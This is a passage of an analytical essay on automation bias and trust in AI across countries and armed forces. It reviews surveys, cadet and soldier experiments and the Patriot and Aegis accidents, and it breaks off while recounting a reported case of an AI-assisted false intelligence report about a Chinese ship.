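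The fair AI would allow the better comparison between the countries, because Germans in the experiment tended to prefer German applicants and Italians tended to prefer Italian ones. Germans would therefore agree with an AI that favoured Germans more often than Italians would, even if both ignored its advice. About 240 professionals in each country received recommendations from the fair AI and made 12 choices each. If the correlation between one person's choices were 0.1, this sample would be large enough to detect a difference of about 5 percentage points between the countries.

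Interviews with 13 of the participants help explain how norms affect such decisions. They saw their job as representing their employer's point of view, and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. The argument from cultural tightness describes these kinds of pressure, but here they came from employers rather than national culture.

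### The language of the advice

Countries can also differ because software words its advice differently in each language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied this in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* by testing bilingual people in both languages. They recruited 45 speakers each for English-French, English-German and English-Japanese.

Participants saw 60 difficult geography questions, half of them in each language. With each question came the opening words of a chatbot's reply, such as "I think it's" or "It's definitely", but not the answer itself. They then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. The researchers also measured how often chatbots were wrong when they expressed strong confidence, using a different set of multiple-choice questions. These are the results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

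| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident replies that people relied on | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Confident replies that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Risk of relying on a wrong reply (the product of the two) | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The risk per confident reply was about 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English. Well over half of this gap arose because the chatbot's confident replies were wrong more often in Japanese. If people had relied on confident replies at the English rate of 66.3% in both languages, the risk in Japanese would still have been 9.9%.

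Hedges, phrases like "I think" and "maybe" that express doubt, also had less effect in Japanese. Japanese speakers use them routinely, and GPT-4o hedged in 59% of its Japanese replies. Yet the same bilingual people relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English, probably because they took the hedges as politeness rather than as a warning. Translating an English warning word for word could therefore leave Japanese users less cautious than English-speaking ones.

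This experiment shows an effect of language, not country, since many bilingual participants may live outside the countries where their other language is the main one. It also measures people's willingness to rely on an answer before seeing it, and someone who could read the answer might spot the error. Rathi and colleagues combined error rates from one set of questions with human choices on another, so their risk figures are rough estimates.

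The finding means that a difference in reliance between countries can come from a few words in the interface. If Japanese participants followed advice more often than Americans in an experiment with translated messages, researchers would have to rule out the wording as the cause before attributing the result to deference or strict norms. They could do this by giving bilingual people in each country the task in both languages, or by using advice without words, such as a coloured border around an aircraft.

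### National averages and individual people

Even a real difference between national averages is weak evidence about a particular person. In the drone experiment, country explained about 8% of the variation in students' initial trust in automation, and the other 92% was among students from the same country. If trust followed a normal distribution in each group, a randomly chosen American student would have trusted automation more than a randomly chosen Turkish student about 70% of the time, so a prediction based on nationality would have been wrong for about 30% of such pairs.

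A country's power distance score may not describe its students or soldiers well either. Chien's team therefore had each student fill in questionnaires about their personality and cultural values. *Relation between trust attitudes towards automation, Hofstede's cultural dimensions and big five personality traits* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2016) reports that individual differences significantly affected trust in all three countries. Checking whether deferential people accept more of automation's errors than others in their own country would be a stronger test of the argument from power distance, because it would not depend on a handful of national averages. Even then, a pattern among individuals might not explain differences between countries.

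Professions have their own cultures, partly because they select and train their members. In all 19 countries for which Helmreich's group published the figure, pilots agreed strongly that they liked their job, averaging at least 4.5 out of 5. Many also claimed that emergencies did not impair their decisions. Pilots of any nationality who believe this may see little need to check their own judgement or the computer's.

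The objection has limits, because pilots' attitudes to hierarchy and automation still varied widely between countries even though they shared a profession. But the relevant average for an air force is that of its own operators, who may differ from the general public in age, education and training.

Employers can differ as much as nations do. Helmreich and colleagues asked pilots at two airlines whether management would act on their safety suggestions, and 68% agreed at one and 19% at the other. At one airline 97% of pilots were proud to work there, while at another fewer than 20% were. The researchers do not name the airlines or their countries, so national differences could explain part of these gaps. A survey of one airline per country would have the same problem; it would need several employers in each country to separate national differences from differences between employers.

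## What surveys of trust in AI show about countries

Experiments on reliance on AI rarely cover more than a few countries. Surveys can cover dozens because researchers only have to ask people questions, but the answers don't show what people do when AI gives them wrong advice.

### Trust in 47 countries

For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 adults in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The University of Melbourne ran the study with funding from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. This edition was still on the study's website in June 2026.

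About 46% of participants were willing to trust AI. The share was 39% in advanced economies and 57% in emerging ones, which include China. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was highest in Nigeria (5.3), India (5.2) and China (5.0), and lowest in Finland (3.2). The survey covered eight of the nine countries in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, all except Russia. Apart from China, the averages in these countries ranged only from 3.5 in France and Japan to 4.1 in South Korea.

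The differences between these national averages seem to last. In 17 countries, the researchers asked different people similar questions in 2022. The national averages for stated willingness to rely on AI in 2022 and 2024 had a correlation of 0.92, or 0.83 without China and India. Lasting differences could still come from response style or from the kind of people who join online panels. For example, 87% of the Indian participants had a university degree, compared with 31% of the German participants. But Gillespie and colleagues report that the differences between countries remained when they controlled for age and education.

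The trust score also combines willingness to rely on AI's output and willingness to share information with it. In healthcare, 57% of people would share information with an AI system but only 48% would rely on its output. A country could therefore score low because its people worry about privacy, even if they accept most of AI's recommendations.

### Using AI output without checking it

Gillespie and colleagues also asked employees how often they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it. About 66% had done so, including 24% who said they did it rarely. The University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) published separate summaries for China, Austria and India. KPMG released the American figures, and the news site Bailiwick Express reported the British ones.

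| | Trust in AI (1 to 7) | Relied on AI output without evaluating it | Made mistakes at work because of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 5.2 | 81% | 73% |
| China | 5.0 | 78% | 73% |
| Austria | 3.9 | 62% | 52% |
| United Kingdom | 3.9 | 58% | 54% |
| United States | 3.8 | 58% | 57% |

In these five countries, people who trust AI more seem to check it less. But the 66% counts everyone who had ever skipped a check, and the national figures appear to do the same, so they depend on how often people use AI. If a worker fails to check 2% of the time, the chance of at least one lapse in n uses is:

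chance of at least one lapse = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

After 50 uses, 64% of such workers would have skipped a check at least once, rising to 78% after 75 uses. These shares are close to the Austrian and Chinese figures, even though every worker in the example is equally careful. In the survey, 96% of Indian and 93% of Chinese employees used AI at work, compared with 66% of American and 60% of British employees.

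About 63% of employees with AI training reported complacent or inappropriate use of AI, compared with 46% of those without training. Trained employees use AI more often, which explains part of this gap but not all of it. Yet they were also more likely to say that they engaged critically with AI most of the time (53% against 40%).

Government and public administration was among the sectors where employees used AI least. After accounting for frequency of use, Gillespie and colleagues found no differences between industries in complacent or inappropriate use. Their survey therefore gives no reason to expect officials to use AI more carefully than employees in other industries, such as banking.

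The figures on mistakes are ambiguous too, because people can only report the mistakes they notice. Americans reported slightly more mistakes than Austrians, although fewer Americans had skipped checks. The Americans may have made more mistakes or noticed more of them.

### Democracy and attitudes to AI

Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, looked for a political explanation of the national averages. Their Hungarian working paper, which has not gone through peer review, compares Gillespie's data with the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index, which runs from 0 to 10. The table gives the change in each attitude associated with one additional point of democracy:

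| Controls | Acceptance of AI (1 to 5) | Perceived trustworthiness (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.133 | −0.173 | −0.179 |
| Population and income | −0.066 | −0.104 | −0.093 |
| AI literacy | −0.034 | −0.068 | −0.051 |
| Both | −0.046 | −0.068 | −0.044 |

The population and income controls are the share of women, average age, education and GDP per person. AI literacy covers self-rated knowledge and skill, and whether people have had training. With all the controls, the results for acceptance and perceived trustworthiness are still significant at the 5% level, but the result for trust is not. The estimate is that a country scoring five points lower for democracy than another would score 0.22 points higher for trust, with an uncertainty range from about 0.1 points lower to 0.5 points higher.

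Kiss and Rosa-García had only 47 observations for 11 explanatory variables, so they could not control for much else. But the negative relationship persisted when they left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and when they used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom.

They suggest that people who are used to unexplained decisions by the authorities may also accept them from AI, or that people who defer to authority also defer to machines. This resembles the argument from power distance. But people in less democratic countries may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes, in which case their answers would overstate their trust. National averages can't distinguish between these explanations.

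An earlier study by Pham and colleagues, which Kiss and Rosa-García cite, covered 4,004 people in eight European countries. People in what the index calls flawed democracies had a more positive attitude to AI overall than those in full democracies, but the two groups did not differ in their trust in AI solutions. So it would be premature to assume that an authoritarian state's soldiers accept more of their software's errors. Even if the public there trusts AI more, nobody has shown that the soldiers do, or that they check the software's output less as a result.

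### An AI doctor and AI in healthcare

The use people have in mind also affects their answers. Gillespie and colleagues found that healthcare was the most trusted application of AI in 42 of the 47 countries they surveyed. Yet in the 35-country survey by Yankouskaya and colleagues, people were least willing to accept an AI as a doctor and most willing to accept one as a companion, followed by mental-health adviser and teacher.

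The two results are compatible. People who trust AI in healthcare may imagine a human doctor using it, whereas Yankouskaya's participants had to say whether they would let "an AI generated doctor" diagnose them. The companion role may have ranked first because the question described help with "day-to-day tasks", which an ordinary digital assistant could provide. Trust in online information was the strongest predictor of willingness in all four roles.

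The national differences in this survey are in whether people would hand over a role to AI at all. Officials and soldiers usually work with software their employer has already installed, so they have to decide whether to accept a particular recommendation, not whether to hand over the role.

### Managers who might be exposed

Radu (2026), in *AI Decision Bias Risk Among European Managers*, estimated how many managers are in a position where automation bias could do harm. She used answers from 7,637 managers and supervisors in 28 countries, collected for the European Social Survey in 2022 and 2023. She counted people as exposed if they met three conditions:

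- They used the internet for at least four hours a day.
- They rated their control over their own daily work at 7 or more out of 10.
- They rated their influence on their organisation's policy at 7 or more out of 10.

By this definition, 30.9% were exposed, from 14.6% in Austria to 49.4% in Israel. The survey did not ask about using AI at work, as Radu acknowledges, and most of these people answered when generative AI was new or not yet available. A manager who spends the day in video meetings could count as exposed without seeing an AI recommendation.

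Radu concludes that internet use is by far the strongest predictor of exposure, but this is largely true by definition because people had to use the internet at least four hours a day to count as exposed. The national differences may mainly reflect how much managers work online and how much freedom they have. That freedom could even protect against automation bias if it let them reject a recommendation without asking permission.

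Radu's ranking also differs from the ranking by trust. Finland has the lowest trust score of Gillespie's 47 countries but above-average exposure in Radu's study (34.1%). Austria and the United Kingdom have the same trust score, yet their exposure rates are 14.6% and 39.9%. A government looking for countries at risk of automation bias would get a different list from each study.

### From trust to automation bias

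High trust is a mistake only if the software is not reliable enough to justify it. Some of the low trust in Japan might be justified, because Rathi and colleagues found that a chatbot's confident replies were wrong more often in Japanese than in English. Worse performance in other languages can't be the main explanation for low trust in general, since Australians and New Zealanders, who can use chatbots in English, score only 3.6.

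Gillespie and colleagues provide some evidence that trust reduces checking. Employees whose trust in AI at work was one standard deviation higher scored 0.24 standard deviations lower on critical engagement, which covers habits such as verifying AI output. This estimate controls for AI literacy, workplace support and experiences with AI. One standard deviation more AI literacy was associated with a score 0.41 standard deviations higher. If both relationships also held between countries, about 0.6 standard deviations more literacy would offset one standard deviation more trust. People in emerging economies report both higher trust and higher AI literacy, so they do not necessarily check less.

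These findings all rely on employees' own reports of how they check AI output. Gillespie and colleagues warn that people may have under-reported careless use, even in an anonymous survey, because it is embarrassing to admit. How embarrassing it is may also vary between countries. In China, 87% of employees said they had presented AI-generated content as their own, compared with 54% in Austria. Chinese employees may do this more often, or they may be more willing to admit it.

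Attitudes can even contradict behaviour, as they did among the Turkish students in the drone experiment. In Yankouskaya's survey, women were less willing than men to give AI any of the four roles, but in the aircraft experiment women changed their answers after AI advice slightly more often than men did.

A rough calculation shows what a weak link between trust and behaviour would do to a ranking of countries. Suppose that national trust scores and commission-error rates both follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of r. For two countries chosen at random, the chance that the one with more trust also has the higher error rate is:

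chance of the right order = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

No one has measured the correlation between countries' trust in AI and their error rates. If it were 0.425, the correlation between individuals' stated reliance and behaviour in one experiment, there would be a 64% chance that the more trusting of two randomly chosen countries had the higher error rate, compared with 50% if trust and error rates were unrelated. The chance would be higher for countries with very different levels of trust. With Gillespie's scores, there would be an 86% chance that China had a higher error rate than Japan, but only a 53% chance that the United Kingdom had a higher rate than the United States.

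The true correlation between countries could be higher than 0.425, because averaging over many people removes some of the randomness in individual answers. It could also be close to zero or negative if countries with more trust also had better training or more practice at spotting errors.

### Surveys as an early warning

Surveys can still help a government or an alliance decide where to look for automation bias first. They are cheap enough to repeat in dozens of countries, and the national averages are stable enough to show where trust is unusually high. Among employees with similar AI literacy, those who trust AI more also tend to engage with it less critically. An alliance that could afford to test operators in only five member states would have some reason to include those where trust was highest. If a test there found no problem, the alliance would have lost little beyond its cost.

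The greater danger is that a low trust score reassures people. Finland's armed forces might skip testing operators for automation bias because Finns distrust AI, although the survey did not examine how Finnish operators use their systems.

Trends in trust can also mislead. In the 17 countries surveyed twice, average trust in AI at work fell from 4.5 to 4.3 between 2022 and 2024, while the share of employees using it rose from 54% to 67%. A ministry that tracked only the trust score would have thought the risk was falling, even though more employees were in a position to accept an AI's mistakes. It is reasonable to test operators earlier in countries where trust is high, but low trust does not justify skipping the tests.

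## Soldiers' reliance on automation

Military operators may behave differently from the public of their own country, because armed forces select them, train them and give them orders about when to follow a machine. In their study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues give reasons why officers might be more prone to automation bias than civilians. Officers under pressure to decide quickly may leave decisions to the software even if they know it makes mistakes. They may also expect too much of a machine that is meant to be accurate, because they know how fallible people are in battle, and they may know little about how AI works.

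There are also reasons to expect the opposite. West Point teaches every cadet about military technology, whatever their major. Cadets can also expect to use such systems when lives are at stake, so they have a stronger motive than most students to learn what the systems can't do.

### Cadets and young civilians

Kahn and colleagues tested these expectations in May 2025 by giving cadets the aircraft identification task from the nine-country experiment. The director of a compulsory course on international relations emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

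The main analysis covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture:

| | Cadets | Young civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds in which they followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rounds counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted rate of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

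The 3.9% and 9.0% figures understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in about half of those. The last row, from a regression limited to rounds in which the AI was wrong, gives a rate between 4.4% and 12.1% for cadets and between 15.0% and 21.3% for civilians.

In the regression, which adjusts for age, sex, AI background, attitudes to AI and practice scores, a cadet's odds of following wrong advice were about 0.4 times a civilian's, but the data are compatible with anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The cadets probably made fewer errors than the civilians, but how many fewer is uncertain because the cadets made only 20 in all.

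Even the rates in the last row include rounds in which the wrong advice agreed with a wrong first answer, so they are not strictly commission-error rates. If people's first answers were as accurate in the easier rounds as during practice, wrong advice contradicted 77% of the cadets' answers and 52% of the civilians'. Dividing the rates by these shares gives commission-error rates of about 11% for the cadets and 35% for the civilians.

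### Better at identifying aircraft

The cadets were much better at the task, and this alone could explain why they made fewer errors. Suppose that people either know the answer or guess, and that half of their guesses are right. The civilians got 52% right, so they would have known 4% of the answers and guessed 96%, which means 48% of their first answers were lucky guesses. The cadets got 77% right, so they would have known 54% and guessed 46%, which means only 23% were lucky guesses.

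Suppose also that people always keep an answer they know, and that cadets and civilians give up a guess equally often when the AI contradicts it. Then:

rate of following wrong advice = share of lucky guesses × rate of giving up a guess

The AI contradicted 48% of the civilians' guesses, and the civilians gave up 38% of those, or 18.2% of all their guesses. It contradicted 23% of the cadets' guesses. If the cadets had also given up 38% of those, they would have given up 8.7% of all their guesses, close to the regression's figure of 8.3%. Cadets who were as deferential as the civilians, but recognised more aircraft, would therefore have produced almost the same result.

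The regression provides some evidence against this explanation, because it controls for practice scores, which did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. But a score from five rounds is mostly luck, so controlling for it removes only a small part of the difference in skill. Kahn and colleagues could instead control for the accuracy of each participant's first answers over all ten test rounds, which would be a better measure of skill.

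If skill at recognising aircraft fully explained the cadets' advantage, an army would still benefit, because soldiers who can check the software catch more of its errors. But it should then spend its training time on recognising aircraft rather than on lessons about AI. It also couldn't expect the advantage to carry over to tasks in which cadets are no better than civilians, such as judging whether a bank transfer finances terrorism.

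### Nationality, date and training

The cadets attended an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries, so nationality could also explain some of the difference. Kahn and colleagues do not report a separate result for the Americans among the 702 civilians. They could calculate one, but it would be imprecise. If each country contributed equally, there would be about 78 Americans, who would have received wrong AI advice in about 87 easier rounds. Comparing them with the cadets could reliably detect only a gap of at least about 12 percentage points, which is larger than the 10-point gap between the cadets and all the civilians.

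The cadets also took part three years later, when far more people had used chatbots and seen them make confident mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that the task had not changed and that the average person probably still knew little about AI. But they accept that the spread of AI tools since 2022 explains some of the cadets' higher AI background. Civilian students tested in 2025 might also have been more careful.

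Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training caused the difference, though they acknowledge that they can't prove it. Their regression gives little evidence that lessons about AI were the cause, since people with a stronger AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice. The academy may also admit people who were already careful. Testing cadets in their first week and again before graduation, and giving civilian students the same two tests, would help separate the effect of training from that of selection. The cadets in this study were all at least 21, so the study can't show how they behaved when they arrived.

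### The rejection of right advice

Kahn and colleagues also conclude that algorithm aversion, which they define here as rejecting correct advice, was about equally common among cadets and civilians, and much more common than automation bias. But their count appears to include rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer.

The AI was right in about half (796) of the civilians' 1,592 rounds. Right advice can contradict only a wrong first answer, and about 48% of first answers were wrong, so civilians could have rejected right advice in about 380 rounds. The study counts 718 rounds of this "aversion". For the cadets, it counts 229 rounds, although they could have rejected right advice in only about 60. In most of the counted rounds, people must therefore have kept a right answer that the AI agreed with.

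The advice is right half the time, so any group that rarely changes its answers would score a little under 50% on this measure. The similar figures for cadets and civilians therefore provide almost no evidence of how willing either group was to accept a correction.

A better estimate would need the exact number of rounds in which the AI was right. If it was right in half of the cadets' rounds, they accepted about 29 of 59 useful corrections, or about half. But chance variation in the number of rounds in which the AI was right could put that share anywhere from about a tenth to four-fifths. Civilians appear to have accepted about 78 right corrections and 143 wrong ones, although people who were mostly guessing should have accepted similar numbers of each. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the researchers may have misclassified some rounds.

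The study also reports two sets of switching rates. Its summary tables list 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, while the text lists 6.5% and 11.6%, and the study doesn't explain the difference. In both sets, cadets changed their answers about 40% less often than civilians, which could mean they were better at the task, more stubborn, or both.

### Responding to evidence of testing

Cadets paid more attention than civilians to how the message described the adviser. According to the text, cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. For civilians, the rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. Cadets switched at nearly the same rate whether the adviser was an AI (6.5%) or a human (6.1%).

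Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it was sensible to give more weight to a tested system. But the assurance was false. The "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets changed more answers for no benefit. Officers like these would depend on honest test reports, and if a manufacturer exaggerated its system's reliability, they might be more easily misled than people who ignore such claims.

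A single trust score also hid differences between the cadets' and civilians' attitudes to AI. On an index from 0 to 1, the cadets scored 0.61 and the civilians 0.59. But the cadets were more likely to disagree than agree that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, by 6.9 percentage points, whereas the civilians were more likely to agree, by 26.6 points. The cadets were more worried than the civilians that AI is dangerous, but also more convinced that it has many beneficial uses. These differences largely cancel out in the average. An armed force that used such an index to find recruits who are overconfident in AI would have missed the difference in beliefs about its accuracy, which matters most for reliance.

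### Israeli soldiers deciding on strikes

Experiments with other armed forces have found little sign of over-reliance. In the largest, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a decision support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

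*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. This gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

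The result is good evidence that soldiers don't always defer to a machine. But people can trust software less than a colleague and still trust it too much. In a hypothetical example, officers propose 100 strikes, of which only 50 are justified, and soldiers approve 80. When software proposes the same strikes, the soldiers approve 70. They rely on the software less but still approve at least 20 strikes that they should have rejected. Shereshevsky's account compares the two sources of advice but does not include how many wrong recommendations the soldiers approved.

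It is also debatable whether this was algorithm aversion or reasonable caution. Soldiers have good reason not to rely on software alone when they have no evidence that it is better and know that bystanders will die.

Whether the added information improved decisions depends on which recommendations it made people accept. According to the abstract, it led to more thoughtful evaluation. But in other experiments, explanations sometimes made people more willing to accept both right and wrong advice. If the same happened here, closing the gap between human and AI advice would lead to more mistaken strikes.

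### Australian cadets who ignored the labels

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues used advice they knew to be wrong in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield*. In 2024 they asked 81 cadets and trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy to imagine operating a remote-controlled gun that protected a patrol. Each participant watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a stranger approached with a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera. Participants could shoot by clicking a mouse, but their orders allowed them to fire only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

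Some clips had labels like those of real object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on whether the cadets decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets relied on what they could see for themselves. The researchers had warned them that the labels might be inaccurate, which may have led some to ignore the labels.

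If the published estimates come from a standard logistic model, they imply that, in the higher-resolution clips of a person leaving a cabin, the cadets made the right decision about 93% of the time when the person had a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the person had a camera. The cadets chose to shoot most of the people carrying cameras, and a correct label did not clearly help them avoid this error.

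However, the experiment had only 81 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect. By a rough calculation from the same estimates, the data are compatible both with correct labels having no benefit over wrong ones and with their raising the share of right decisions about a person with a camera by up to 18 percentage points. Dobos and colleagues rightly warn against concluding that such labels will have no influence in a real battle.

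These results also don't show that Australian cadets are less prone to automation bias than American ones, because differences between the experiments might explain the different results. The Australians watched a person for up to 20 seconds after a warning that the software could be wrong. The West Point cadets had 10 seconds or less to examine an aircraft, and some messages assured them that the adviser had undergone extensive testing.

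Neither experiment lasted long enough for participants to get used to a reliable system, so these results can't rule out complacency in experienced crews.

### What senior officers say they would trust

Senior officers decide how an army uses AI, which cadets will not do for many years. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were aged 36 to 55, and the American armed forces choose their generals and admirals from this group.

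He used a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of a scenario at random so that researchers can estimate the effect of each one separately. Officers read about a large war in which the US Army adopted a new AI-enabled technology. Nine features varied, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how independently it acted and how many civilians died. After each of nine scenarios, the officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1. These are some of the effects:

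| Change in the scenario | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Highest instead of lowest number of civilian deaths | −0.31 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with humans | −0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 |

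These officers' trust in the AI technology did not clearly depend on whether it was based on the ground, in the air or in space. Their trust also did not depend on whether an adversary such as China or an ally such as France had adopted the technology too, though fear of falling behind a rival might still push a government to buy AI.

Lushenko argues that the results contradict claims that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. The results do show that the officers' stated trust depends on sensible considerations, but no officer received a recommendation or had to decide whether to follow it. The scenarios also described how many civilians had died and how many soldiers the technology had saved, which an operator can't know when deciding, so some answers may express approval of an outcome more than trust in a system.

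Soldiers' statements that they are cautious about AI are weak evidence that they use it carefully, and such caution could also lead them to rely on it too little. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, however good it became. Someone who acted on that view would reject advice from a system known to be better than any human.

### Patriot and Aegis

What individual officers think of AI matters less if their service tells them to follow the machine. In their 2024 report, Kahn and colleagues compare two air-defence systems, the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis. Both use radar to track aircraft and missiles and can guide a missile to destroy them. Both also offer similar levels of automation:

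| Division of work | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| The crew identifies each radar track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| The system identifies tracks | One automatic identification mode | Three functions that the crew can turn on separately or together |
| The system selects threats and the crew decides whether to fire | Semi-automatic engagement | "Auto SM" |
| The system fires unless the crew stops it | Automatic engagement | "Auto-Special" |

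The two services used these options differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, on the grounds that the crew has very little time to decide once the system has classified a target as a ballistic missile. Patriot's good performance in the 1991 Gulf War also gave operators a reason to trust it. Critics complained that operators were trained through rote drills that did not exercise their judgement.

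During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, which required a human to approve the shot, and an operator confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target.

Kahn and colleagues regard this as automation bias. Under Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, though, that depends on whether a properly trained operator could have recognised the error in the time available. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and found fault with its operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software. If the display hid the evidence that a track was friendly, the operator was not careless, and telling him to be more sceptical would have helped little.

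The default mode raises a similar problem, because a soldier who lets an automatic system fire may be doing what his service expects of him. Kahn and colleagues point out in the West Point study that if senior officers write procedures instructing personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with those officers. An experiment on individual soldiers would not detect that fault.

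The Navy gave its crews a larger role. Several qualified officers and enlisted sailors on an Aegis ship help identify a radar track, and they can do this manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the equipment for identifying friend or foe, which sends a radio query that friendly aircraft should answer, may malfunction. It advises crews to send as many aircraft as possible to investigate a contact that doesn't answer.

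But the same manual tells crews to assume that the contact is an enemy if time is short and they can't get the correct response. A crew following this rule could fire on a friendly aircraft with a broken radio even if it didn't trust the computer. The manual also tells sailors to train until their actions become almost second nature, which is similar to the drills that critics blamed the Army for. The services therefore differ more clearly in their default settings and crews than in their training.

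Giving humans more authority did not prevent the worst accident. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. According to the 2024 report by Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The crew was fighting Iranian ships at the time and had received warnings of an attack that weekend. The year before, an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the USS *Stark*.

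The two accounts by Kahn and her co-authors differ on what went wrong. In the 2024 report, the crew apparently failed to recognise the correct information, while in the West Point study they rejected it. If the sailors saw the correct reading and disbelieved it, more confidence in Aegis might have saved the airliner. If they misread the screen under stress, their trust in the system was not the main problem, and a clearer display would have been more useful.

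The comparison is strong evidence that two services of one country can organise similar machines in different ways, but weaker evidence about how often their crews accept errors, because it relies on a few accidents 15 years apart. Accidents also leave out the occasions on which crews rightly accepted or rejected a recommendation. The manual that illustrates the Navy's caution dates from three years after the *Vincennes* disaster, so it may not describe how that crew had trained. Some of the difference may also come from the threats each service expects. A unit that has to stop ballistic missiles has more reason to let the system fire automatically than one that mostly watches aircraft.

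### Separating service from nation

Testing soldiers and civilians in several countries, as in the study outlined earlier, would also show whether military service matters more than nationality. This table gives invented commission-error rates for two countries:

| | Soldiers | Civilians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Country B | 14% | 24% | 10 points |

If soldiers' error rate were 10 points lower than civilians' in both countries, while the two countries differed by only 4 points, service would matter more than nationality. If country B's soldiers instead had the same 24% error rate as its civilians, the benefit would be specific to country A's armed forces, perhaps because of how they train. Of the four groups needed for this comparison (soldiers and civilians from each country), the West Point study includes only American soldiers, and it compares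 them with a mixed group of civilians from nine countries.

Such a study would have to be large. Testing whether soldiers and civilians differ by the same amount in both countries requires estimating four rates, while a simple comparison of two groups requires only two. Detecting a difference of a given size therefore takes about twice as many people in each group and, because there are twice as many groups, about four times as many people in total.

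Research on other armed forces mostly concerns attitudes. Lushenko cites Miron and colleagues' finding that the attitudes of senior British officers at a staff college towards AI depended on largely the same considerations as those of American officers. That fits the idea of a shared professional culture. But British and American officers often train and fight together, so the similarity may not extend to countries outside their alliances. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify* mentions studies of Australian and Korean soldiers but calls them more descriptive than experimental. Lushenko concludes that evidence is still lacking on how cultural differences affect military trust in AI.

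The experiments with American, Israeli and Australian personnel can't fill this gap, because each used a different task and measured a different outcome. None included Chinese or Russian soldiers. The nine-country experiment recruited in both countries, but it tested the urban public. A planner who used those results to predict how a Chinese air-defence crew would behave would be assuming that selection, training and orders make no difference. The contrast between Patriot and Aegis gives good reason to doubt that.

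Comparing armed forces through Patriot is practical because several countries operate it. Their crews could work through the same recorded radar tracks in a simulator, including some that the system had wrongly labelled hostile. If American Patriot crews behaved more like foreign Patriot crews than like American sailors on Aegis ships, the system and the way armies use it would probably matter more than nationality. Allied governments could begin without an experiment by comparing their default modes, how many people check a track and who has the authority to stop a launch.

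## How accepted errors lead to strikes and crises

A Patriot operator can turn a wrong label into a missile launch with a single confirmation. Most military recommendations pass through more people before anyone acts on them. Each person can stop an error, but can also make it look more credible to the next.

### The Chinese cargo ship

In spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and an analyst had used AI to prepare it, as Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed for CNN in September. Two summaries of CNN's account, Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China with false intel* and The Maritime Executive's *AI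 Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, trace the error step by step:

1. The source was intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of goods on board.
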